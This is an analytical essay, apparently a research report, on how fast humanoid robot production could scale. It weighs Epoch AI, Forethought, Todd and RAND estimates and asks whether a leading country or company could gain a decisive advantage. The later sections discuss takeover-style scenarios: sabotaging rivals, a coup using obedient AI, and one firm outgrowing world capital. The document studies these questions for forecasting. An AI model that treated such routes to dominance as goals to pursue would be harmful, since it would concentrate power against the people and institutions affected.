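Unwritten knowledge is another difficulty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out by trial and error. But trial and error would still require physical experiments, which take time in a chip factory however capable the AI is.

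Lee and Cotra agree that before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by instructing people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more earlier, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people doing the work the robots can't. Lee thinks at least millions of people would be needed, because somebody has to be at each mine and up each telephone pole.

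Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. The jump in shipments in early 2026 gives Cotra's view limited support, because so few of those robots do ordinary work. Lee was also watching cost and ease of repair, and the short life of robot hands supports his caution.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

Writing out a scenario step by step can reveal whether the steps fit together, as with the 12 million robots a week that *Android Dreams* requires. It can also show which steps the rest of the scenario depends on. *Android Dreams* depends mainly on whether robots can learn precise movement from ordinary video, and AI 2027 on whether superintelligence can redesign robots and factories with few physical trials. Both also depend on how fast new factories can be built. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that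 output can't rise much above its present trend until new factories open.

Readers can't judge how likely a scenario is from the scenario alone. The chances of its steps multiply, so adding detail makes it easier to picture but can only make it less likely. The final outcome may still be more likely than the full scenario, because robots could reach it by another route.

Agreement between these scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems, because their writers read one another's work. *Android Dreams* names AI 2027 as an inspiration. AI 2027 refers readers to a Forethought report, apparently *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), for an account of robot growth, and basically agrees with that account.

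Kokotajlo makes better use of scenarios. He writes a detailed one, checks over time whether events are following it, and moves his forecast earlier or later accordingly. The same method could help decide between the two stories about robots. A model that did most manual jobs in unfamiliar places while people still led the research would favour *Android Dreams*. If robots' hands still wore out within months several years after AI came to lead nearly all software research, that would count heavily against the robot passages of *AI 2027*.

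## How fast robots could be built once they work

After the first robot that can do most manual jobs, it could take years for such robots to change the economy, because factories have to build every one. Epoch AI has estimated how fast robot production could grow in ordinary factories with human workers, and Forethought has estimated how fast robots could multiply once they build more robots themselves.

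### Why the present growth rate misleads

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI published the more detailed of these studies in April 2026. They assume that human engineers and managers direct the expansion without superintelligent AI, and they largely leave out robots building robots. Their estimates for 2025 cover five types of machine.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double, 2022 to 2025 |
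|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure for two reasons. First, output started from a few hundred machines, and growing from hundreds to thousands is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand will run out long before it reaches tens of millions of machines.

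Estimates of the growth rate also vary a lot. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that output grew tenfold in one year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. Four-legged robots are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut prices for these robots to more than 90% below Boston Dynamics' prices, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. Still, the humanoid trend is some evidence of how fast production could grow, since companies have barely begun to invest in automated production lines.

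### What a sudden rise in demand could do

Demand for robots would surge if they could replace manual workers cheaply. To estimate the effect on output, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that suddenly had to produce far more, mostly in wartime. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand jumped. The table's last column applies each case's acceleration to humanoids, using a calculation explained below.

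| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Humanoids a year by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 36 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 17 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 10 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 320 million |
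| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 16 million |

The projection supposes that capable robots arrive at the end of 2027. By then, Epoch AI expects humanoid output to have reached about 200,000 a year and to be doubling every nine months, which is slower than today. Doubling every nine months means growing 2^(12/9), or 2.52, times a year. If the shock multiplies that growth by s, then three years later

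output = 200,000 × (2.52 × s)³

Without any shock, s is 1 and output reaches 3.2 million a year. Denain and Rivière consider accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 the most comparable, which gives 8.8 to 34 million. They round this to 10 to 30 million.

The starting point looks reasonable so far. Counterpoint Research counted 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

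The choice of comparison matters more, because the formula cubes the growth figure taken from it. The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the fastest case, synthetic rubber, and the slowest, drones. Excluding synthetic rubber is sensible, since an industry that starts from almost nothing can multiply its output very quickly, though even that industry took four years to build. There is less reason to exclude drones. US tanks are probably the closest match, because their output was already growing about as fast as humanoid output would be. Using them gives an estimate of about 17 million humanoids a year.

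None of these cases closely resembles a general-purpose robot worker. The profits from such a robot could attract far more money than any wartime programme did. But wartime governments could order car makers to switch to making tanks, while a robot company would have to outbid other users for factories and parts.

### Factories and gears

New factories take months to open even in a rush. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Elsewhere, a new plant usually takes two years or more, though converting an American car plant can take only six to ten months.

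Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on Agility Robotics' factory, RoboFab, which they assume will eventually make 6,000 robots a year in 70,000 square feet. It now makes 150 to 500 a year. Based on battery and car plants, they expect the factories to need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At RoboFab's planned staffing of 500, the same floor space would need almost 800,000 workers, although large factories should need fewer workers per robot. An industry of that size could manage even 800,000.

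Parts are a tighter limit. For each part, the most humanoids that factories could make in a year is

ceiling = (world output of the part) / (number in each robot)

and the part with the lowest ceiling sets the limit for the whole robot. Cameras, batteries and bearings are nowhere near it. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run out at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. The lowest ceilings are for precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint.

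| Type of reducer | Made each year | In each humanoid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The current supply of reducers therefore limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. The true limit is lower, because this figure assumes that all reducers go to humanoids, and other machines need them too.

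Robots with better hands would need more reducers, so present supply would cover even fewer of them. The robot in this calculation has simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. Epoch AI estimates that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the total rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, present supply would cover only about 214,000 robots a year. Fingers also need smaller gears, which existing suppliers may not be equipped to make.

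CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that any estimate of demand for components is speculative, because humanoids have no standard list of parts and good supply-chain data don't exist. A maker short of one kind of gear can also redesign the joint around another.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, since factories work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think supply will probably quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. The larger increase would supply enough reducers for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

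Taking factories and parts together, they conclude that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million, but would need unusual luck to exceed 15 million. These figures are well below the 10 to 30 million from the historical cases, mostly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. If output didn't grow that year and then grew at the wartime rates for two years, it would reach 2.5 to 6.1 million. If it instead kept to its old trend during 2028, it would reach 6.3 to 15.5 million, but it would hit the present reducer ceiling of 500,000 by the end of that year. Suppliers would have to start expanding well before the robot makers needed the parts.

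### Robots that build robots

Once robots can do all the work in mines and factories, the number of human workers no longer limits production. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot population would initially double in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of AI to direct the machines. The note prints both formulas inverted, but its answers match the corrected versions below.

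The calculation they trust more treats factories, machines and robots as capital that produces more capital:

doubling time = (value of the capital) / (value it adds each year)

For American manufacturing in 2022, dividing $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of value added gives about two years. The note with these figures has billions instead of trillions, but official figures show that trillions must be right. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturing's value added that year at $2.68 trillion. Its *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all private business assets except housing at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16% for manufacturing.

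Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two-year estimate to one year or less, because superhuman management might make factories two to four times as productive. The shorter estimate depends mostly on that productivity gain, which is a guess.

The formula also leaves out two effects that happen to cancel. New capital can start producing more capital before the first doubling is complete, which would shorten the doubling time from 2 years to 1.4. But new factories take time to build. If capital adds half its own value each year and takes τ years to come into use, its growth rate g satisfies

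g = 0.5 × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of one year, g is 0.35 and the doubling time is back to two years.

Wages are a bigger problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series shows that manufacturers paid $1.02 trillion in 2022, or 38% of their value added. Workers helped produce that value, so robots would have to replace them, and the robots are extra capital that must also double. If they cost as much to run as the workers earned, only $1.66 trillion a year would be left for expansion and the doubling time would rise to 3.3 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper than workers, and they think the gain from running factories day and night will outweigh the cost. But a commenter on Forethought's note pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so two of the industries robots depend on most wouldn't see that gain.

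The other calculation asks how soon a humanoid could earn its own cost:

doubling time = (cost of a robot) / (what it earns in a year)

An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 therefore pays for itself in about five months.

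They consider five months unrealistic because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, new factories have to go up just as fast, and each must recover its cost in about one year. Rushed construction also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about one year.

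Current robots fall far short of the assumed sixfold output. Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* cites a UBTECH executive who told the Financial Times that the company's Walker S2 reaches 30% to 50% of human productivity. At 40%, a robot working three shifts would earn $48,000 a year and take 2.1 years to pay for itself, before any of the corrections. The estimate is for robots as good as people, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows how much the estimate depends on robots reaching that level. Wages would also fall as robots became common, so each new robot would earn less than the last.

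Davidson and Hadshar are less definite than their headline figure suggests. They end their appendix by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years, rather than months or decades", and they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The world's stock of industrial robots is growing far more slowly. Deloitte expected it to rise from 5 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2026. At that rate, it would double in about seven years.

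### Objections to a one-year doubling

The most important objection to the estimate is that it assumes all output goes into making more robots and factories, as Davidson himself acknowledged in the discussion of Forethought's note. Today people consume about 80% of output and invest 20%. If that continued, doublings would take five times as long, or five years instead of one. A government in a military race might come closer to full reinvestment than a consumer economy would.

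Energy could also limit how fast robots are built. A commenter cited research showing that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect the energy needed to make another. A power supply made up only of today's panels couldn't double much faster than that. Others replied that faster doubling is physically possible, since some small plants double in days using sunlight, and thinner panels would take less energy to make. The limit also wouldn't apply at the start, because the first robots could use existing power stations. A billion humanoids drawing 300 watts each would use 300 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the world's electricity, though making them would take more.

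Mines have longer lead times. By one estimate in the discussion, it takes over a decade to explore a deposit and establish that it is worth mining, then 1.8 years to plan the mine and 2.6 to build it. Davidson replied that slow construction doesn't prevent fast doubling. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years, companies can start enough mines to supply eight times as many robots (2³), provided somebody has already found the deposits. With a ten-year delay, companies would have to plan for about 1,000 times as many (2¹⁰), which seems much less practical. Recycling, substitute materials and faster permits could help, but nobody in the discussion calculated by how much.

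### How experience lowers the cost

Robots should become cheaper to make as companies make more of them, and Forethought argues that this would speed up the doublings. If robots take half as much effort to build, the same workforce can double in half the time. An experience curve describes how fast costs fall. If costs halve after every k doublings of production, then after n doublings

cost = (starting cost) × 2^(−n/k)

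There are no reliable data for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate k from other industries. It is between 1 and 2.5 in hardware, about 3 for the whole economy, and up to 10 for some chemicals and energy technologies. The investment firm ARK gives a k of 1 for robots but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

The table shows how long the robot population would take to grow about 1,000-fold, or ten doublings, if the first doubling took one year.

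| Doublings needed to halve the cost | If all output is reinvested | If 20% is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 50 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 29 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |

The curve can't continue forever. Forethought extends it to the point where humanoids would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, when there would be about a billion times the number ever built. Under the fastest assumption, the robot population would by then double in less than a second, which is absurd for anything that has to mine ore and move parts. Factories, machines and power stations would also have to become cheaper at a similar rate, and the slowest to improve would limit the rest.

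Superintelligent AI may not make costs fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production. A commenter on Forethought's note argued that it would, because a better engineer learns more from each experiment. Davidson expected mainly a single jump. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would need to build only 10 billion robots to reach a cost that people would reach after 100 billion, and costs would then keep falling at the same rate per doubling. He accepted, though, that human progress might stall at a point that AI could get past.

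### Todd's billion robots a year

A much faster estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the weight of the cars that the world makes each year:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

At 80 kg each, that is enough for 1.7 billion humanoids. He assumes factories could convert half of this capacity, which would give about 850 million robots a year, or roughly a billion. He thinks the conversion could take under five years, much like car makers' switch to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

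Todd expects the cost of a humanoid to fall by 20% with each doubling of production. A robot that cost $100,000 when companies made 10,000 a year would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings. If it worked day and night for three years, that would be about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance might double this, and electricity would add three cents. The AI could cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to become negligible within six years. He concludes that a humanoid would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, projects slightly higher costs of $20,000 to $30,000 per robot and about $2 an hour.

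The running cost assumes the robot lasts three years, but present hands would wear out sooner. At the wear rates given earlier, a $16,000 hand adds more than $16 an hour in busy warehouse work. Even at a tenth of the price, the hand would cost about four times as much per hour as the rest of the hardware.

Weight is also a poor measure of how hard a robot is to build. Most of a car's weight is in large, fairly simple parts, while a humanoid has dozens of precise joints. A reader of Todd's article objected that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because production usually stops for lack of parts. The reader added that precise machines with many joints still need a lot of work by hand, and expected scaling up to take 20 years. According to Epoch AI's figures, a billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times present output.

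The wartime comparison doesn't support five years either. To go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time, output would have to grow tenfold every year. Synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing industry in Epoch AI's comparison, grew 4.65-fold a year, and at that rate the expansion would take seven and a half years. Todd also gives a slower case. If companies can't use car factories and output only doubles each year, it takes 17 years. Neither case includes help from AI or the robots themselves. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical examples, which would cut the 17 years to between two and nine.

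### The delay before the economy changes

If the breakthrough is in software, owners could install it on robots they already have. On Epoch AI's path, there would be perhaps 200,000 humanoids by the end of 2027, too few to matter much outside a handful of companies. By the end of 2030, output of 5 to 10 million a year would imply a total of roughly 5 million humanoids, since most would be new. Even if each did the work of three people by running day and night, they would replace only 15 million workers, which is under 1% of the world's manual workforce if about 2 billion people do physical work.

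How long it then takes to reach 10% of that workforce depends mainly on the doubling time. The table starts from 5 million robots three years after the breakthrough and assumes a constant doubling time.

| Robot population doubles every | Years from breakthrough to 10%, if one robot replaces three workers | If one robot replaces one worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 8 |
| 2 years | 10 | 14 |
| 5 years | 22 | 30 |

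Until robots can run the whole supply chain, the most defensible guess seems to be that robot production would double every two years, because several popular products have grown that fast. That rate implies a delay of 10 to 14 years, within Timothy B. Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. Falling costs or very capable AI could shorten the delay to well under a decade. In Todd's fast case, it would be less than five years.

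Faster growth means smaller immediate benefits. A one-year doubling requires robots to spend nearly all their time making more robots, mines and factories, so households and most employers would notice little until somebody diverted the robots to other work. A country could build a huge industrial base while living standards hardly changed.

Some effects could come much sooner. AI that directs human workers needs no new robots. Drone production can also grow before anyone builds large factories, as it did in Ukraine, where it began in small workshops. Epoch AI thinks the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without running into especially hard limits, so the military balance could shift years before robots do most construction work.

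## Economic models of whether a lead becomes decisive

The first company or country whose robots can do most manual jobs will probably have rivals not far behind. Its robots will start to multiply some months or years before its rivals' robots do. Whether the gap widens or closes depends on how fast growth speeds up, how easily the rivals can copy, and whether anyone uses force. Most models of this question are about AI in general, so they need some adjustment before they apply to robots.

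### When a head start grows and when it fades

In the simplest case, two sides follow the same growth path, with the second a fixed time L behind the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries racing to develop AI, calls L a calendar lag. If both sides grow exponentially with a doubling time D, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table gives this ratio for a one-year lead, along with the time the leader needs to grow from 100,000 robots to one billion, which is about 13 doublings.

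| Doubling time | Leader's robots for each of the follower's | Time from 100,000 robots to one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 13 years |
| 3 months | 16 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 13 months |

The last column shows roughly how long rivals have to respond, which matters as much as the ratio. At quarterly doubling, the leader has 1.6 million robots when the follower has 100,000. That is 16 times as many, but still very few compared with the world's roughly two billion manual workers.

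The ratio changes if growth itself speeds up. A common way to write this is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where x is output or the number of robots, a sets the pace, and b measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and x becomes infinite at a finite date T. At an earlier time t, the ratio is then

leader / follower = (1 + L/(T − t))^(1/b)

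With b = 1 and a one-year lead, the leader is 1.25 times as big as the follower four years before T, twice as big one year before, and 11 times as big a tenth of a year before. The follower stays exactly one year behind throughout. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

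No real economy could reach T. With b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the doubling that starts a tenth of a year before T takes 18 days and the fifth one after that takes about 14 hours. Mining and construction would slow growth well before then, limiting the ratio. The follower then begins to catch up, and if it is on the same path, it reaches the leader's plateau a time L after the leader does. A one-year lead therefore gives the leader about a year alone at the plateau, unless it uses that year to change its rivals' path.

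### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson applies this mathematics to whole economies. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out military intervention.

His main argument is that AI and robots let an economy turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth speeds up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. If it does happen, an ordinary difference in size becomes much larger. At today's growth rate of about 3%, an economy 50% bigger than its rival is 14 years ahead. If the rival is still 14 years behind when both are doubling every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as big.

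Trade makes a decisive lead harder to achieve. Countries that trade with each other grow as one unit, so a United States with 25% of world output would lose to a trading bloc of everyone else. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without falling behind. He says the United States could get there alone by repeating Britain's rise. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 73%. It could also form a bloc with its allies, since together they already produce just over half.

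The British precedent is weak, because Britain's rise from 1% to 8% took four centuries and ended far short of half. The allied bloc barely passes the threshold. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone left.

Passing the threshold by so little also gives hardly any lead in time. The table extends Davidson's method to three cases, assuming that the two sides neither trade with nor copy each other.

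| Leader's share of output at the start | Lead at 3% growth | Doubling time that would take it to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% (United States and allies) | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 60% (Davidson's example) | 14 years | 2 years |
| 73% (United States after a rise like Britain's) | 33 years | 5 years |

Davidson thinks doublings could become that fast at the limits of technology. If the first doubling takes a year, as he estimates, the allied bloc's eight months would bring it to only 61% of world output.

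Cutting off trade would be expensive too, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to recreate the machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies to chip factories. Davidson imagines output falling to a third everywhere and argues that a leader with over half of the total would still be on course to win. He also thinks the leader would recover quickly, but that depends on how fast output doubles. Recovering from a fall to a third would take 19 months if output doubles every year, but about seven weeks if it doubles every month. The fall could also be worse for the leader than for its rivals, since they would have more countries to trade with.

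Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that the leader has to discover each technology while the others can copy it. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. He points out that the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. Robots may be even harder to keep secret, because anyone who buys one can take it apart.

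Ordinary business would also lead to copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad, for example to German manufacturers. German factories might then make the first capable robots, which would build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

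Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He isn't sure that any country would. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips in order to leave authoritarian countries behind. Another possibility is a small group that takes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government.

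His second argument is that a country could grow enormously by taking control of unclaimed resources in the rest of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of space. In that case, expanding into space wouldn't create dominance, but it could make temporary dominance permanent. A country that had temporarily reached 90% of world output could claim 90% of the new resources and keep them after its rivals had caught up in technology. This route needs a large industry in space, so it would come after the thirteen doublings rather than replace them.

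### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates copying. He first set out his view in 2019, arguing that since the Industrial Revolution a 30-year lead in technology has been enough to defeat the rest of the world. In naval warfare, for example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much. He expected leaks and spying to stay at roughly their present speed because they depend on people.

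He later found a mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company keeps 100 discoveries secret and a rival makes 100 discoveries a year, the company is a year ahead. If general progress makes the rival ten times faster, the same 100 secrets give the company a lead of only about five weeks. A company that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research benefits mostly from progress that helps its rivals equally. It stays ahead, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically as that progress speeds up.

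The correction matters most when many companies and countries contribute to progress, and much less when one project produces most of it, which is the case Kokotajlo had in mind when he debated Davidson's essay with him in 2025. For example, if the leader's AI designs new products 100 times faster than people could, German engineers who take apart one of its robots would need months or years to copy it, because they still work at human speed. By then the robot would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know how the leader's technology worked once AI did the research. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it was far enough ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

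Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI as well. If AI makes designing a robot from scratch 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with more clues. He also thought that most copying draws on products and publications, with only a small part coming from spies and hackers.

The disagreement then narrowed to how good the rivals' AI would be. Kokotajlo estimated from AI 2027 that during an intelligence explosion, a project six months behind could be doing research 100 times more slowly than the leader. Davidson accepted that copying might well be too slow in that case. But he expects the intelligence explosion to end when software runs into limits, after which the rivals' AI would soon be about as good as the leader's. If the robot economy still had many years of growth ahead, the rivals would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the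 intelligence explosion to overlap with the robot economy's explosive growth, and thinks the leader would use its temporary superiority to sabotage the others.

Davidson's view is better supported if robots multiply slowly. A leader six months ahead can increase its stock of robots by only 41% with yearly doubling, but 64-fold with monthly doubling, before rivals have AI of the same quality. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires either very fast robot production or successful sabotage, and Davidson considers sabotage the stronger of the two arguments. Neither author has direct evidence about how fast one superhuman AI could copy another's designs.

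### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives a more formal model of a leading and a following bloc. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance. This is a weaker idea than Bostrom's, because a richer bloc may be unable to force others to do anything.

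The model tracks three gaps between the blocs, all measured in logarithms: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. In simplified form, each gap changes every year as follows.

- Change in technology gap = λx × (technology gap) + β × (gap in AI actually in use)
- Change in use gap = ρ × (technology gap) + λz × (use gap) − (a penalty if hardware is short)
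- Change in hardware gap = μ × (income gap) + λh × (hardware gap)

Each equation also has a term for the leader's head start, meaning a period of extra growth from outside the model rather than a calendar lag. The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Income depends on technology, use and ordinary capital, which adjusts either quickly or slowly.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range | Basis |
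|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge at the low end, assumptions about self-improving AI at the high end |
| λz | How fast a gap in use closes | −0.36 to −0.09 | Adoption of smartphones and other technologies |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip plants and data centres |
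| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Cloud spending today, wartime mobilisation |
| β | How much use improves the technology | 0 to 1 | No data |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 | No data |

There are three ways for the leader's advantage to run away. The technology gap can feed itself, as in an intelligence explosion, which happens when λx is positive. Use and improvement can also reinforce each other. As long as hardware isn't short, the condition for this is

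β × ρ > λx × λz

If each gap would otherwise shrink by about 20% a year, this loop outweighs the shrinking once β and ρ are both above 0.2. Lastly, the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which allows more use, better technology and still more income. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader, because the follower can't afford the hardware it lacks.

Sytsma drew values at random from these ranges for 4,000 simulated races. About half ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made this more likely:

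| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, capital adjusts quickly | 100-fold gap, capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The blocs converged in another 21% of the races. The remaining 28% also count as decisive because the gap was still growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which most people wouldn't call decisive.

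These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, so it would be a mistake to read them as probabilities. Every value above zero makes the blocs diverge by construction, and 62.5% of the draws from the range of −0.30 to 0.50 are above zero. Those draws produced 1,942 of the 2,024 races that reached a 100-fold gap. Roughly 78% of the draws with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and the share of races reaching a 100-fold gap would have fallen below 25%.

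The upper limit of 0.50 is mostly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after rivals copy it. Multiplying these by today's rate of progress gives 0.53. The share that remains after copying sums up the whole disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo, and no evidence shows that it is a quarter.

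Sytsma tested other assumptions that mattered little. Lowering capital's share of income from 30% to 10% changed the share of decisive outcomes by less than one percentage point, and counting a 50-fold gap as decisive, instead of a 100-fold one, added about one point. He also notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, which seems likely, the gap could level off at a large size instead of growing forever.

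To test whether the follower could escape, he then changed the model's parameters once the leader was five times as rich, to represent tight controls on the leader's chips and supply chains. In races with a self-feeding technology gap, even strong controls prevented a 100-fold gap only 11.5% of the time. In the others they worked 92.8% of the time, though this figure comes from only about 80 races. Acting earlier generally helped. However, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would probably struggle to impose such controls unless it owned something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML.

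The model's largest omission for robotics is the robots themselves. It assumes that AI can replace human labour at every task, but the only hardware it includes is chips, data centres and energy. It leaves out building robots, wear on parts such as hands, and opening factories to make gears. Adding these would slow both blocs and give the follower more time, although it could also strengthen the hardware loop if the leader bought up the scarce parts first. The model also omits trade between the blocs, alliances and war.

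### From a leading country to a leading company

A company that leads in robotics has to obtain land, power stations, suppliers and an army from someone else, whereas a country already has them.

| What dominance requires | A large country | A single company |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and machines | Starts with a large share of the world's | Starts with almost none |
| Land and energy | Can change its planning laws and requisition sites | Needs permits and contracts |
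| Suppliers | Can restrict exports and bargain as a state | Can be refused or overcharged |
| Secrecy | Must stop its own firms from making profitable sales | Has only itself to restrain |
| Money | Can tax firms that use public technology | Loses revenue if it refuses to sell |
| Protection | Has its own armed forces | Depends on a state that could take it over |

Davidson discusses the company's route in an appendix and considers it possible but unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. During the months or years before a rival caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company couldn't simply buy most of it.

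The company would have to build up its own physical capital. Davidson supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months. To pass the world's total of $400 trillion, its capital must double nearly nine times, or about once a month. At his estimate of one doubling a year, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, or 0.4% of that total.

Although Davidson would still bet against the company, he has since become somewhat less sceptical. The company's capital would not have to double this fast until the explosion in AI software had ended, and by then the company would have better AI and more experience with robots. The most plausible case he now sees is a company with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double every month at first and then faster. The doubling has to speed up because, at a constant one-month doubling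 time, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the world's capital.

The physical requirements are also large. A billion humanoids would use more than half as much electricity as the United States does now, though that is a small share of the world's total. If Epoch AI's estimate of factory space holds at that scale, making a billion a year would take about 1,000 square kilometres of factory floor, nearly the area of Hong Kong. A company could spread its operations over many countries, but then many governments could tax them, inspect them or shut them down.

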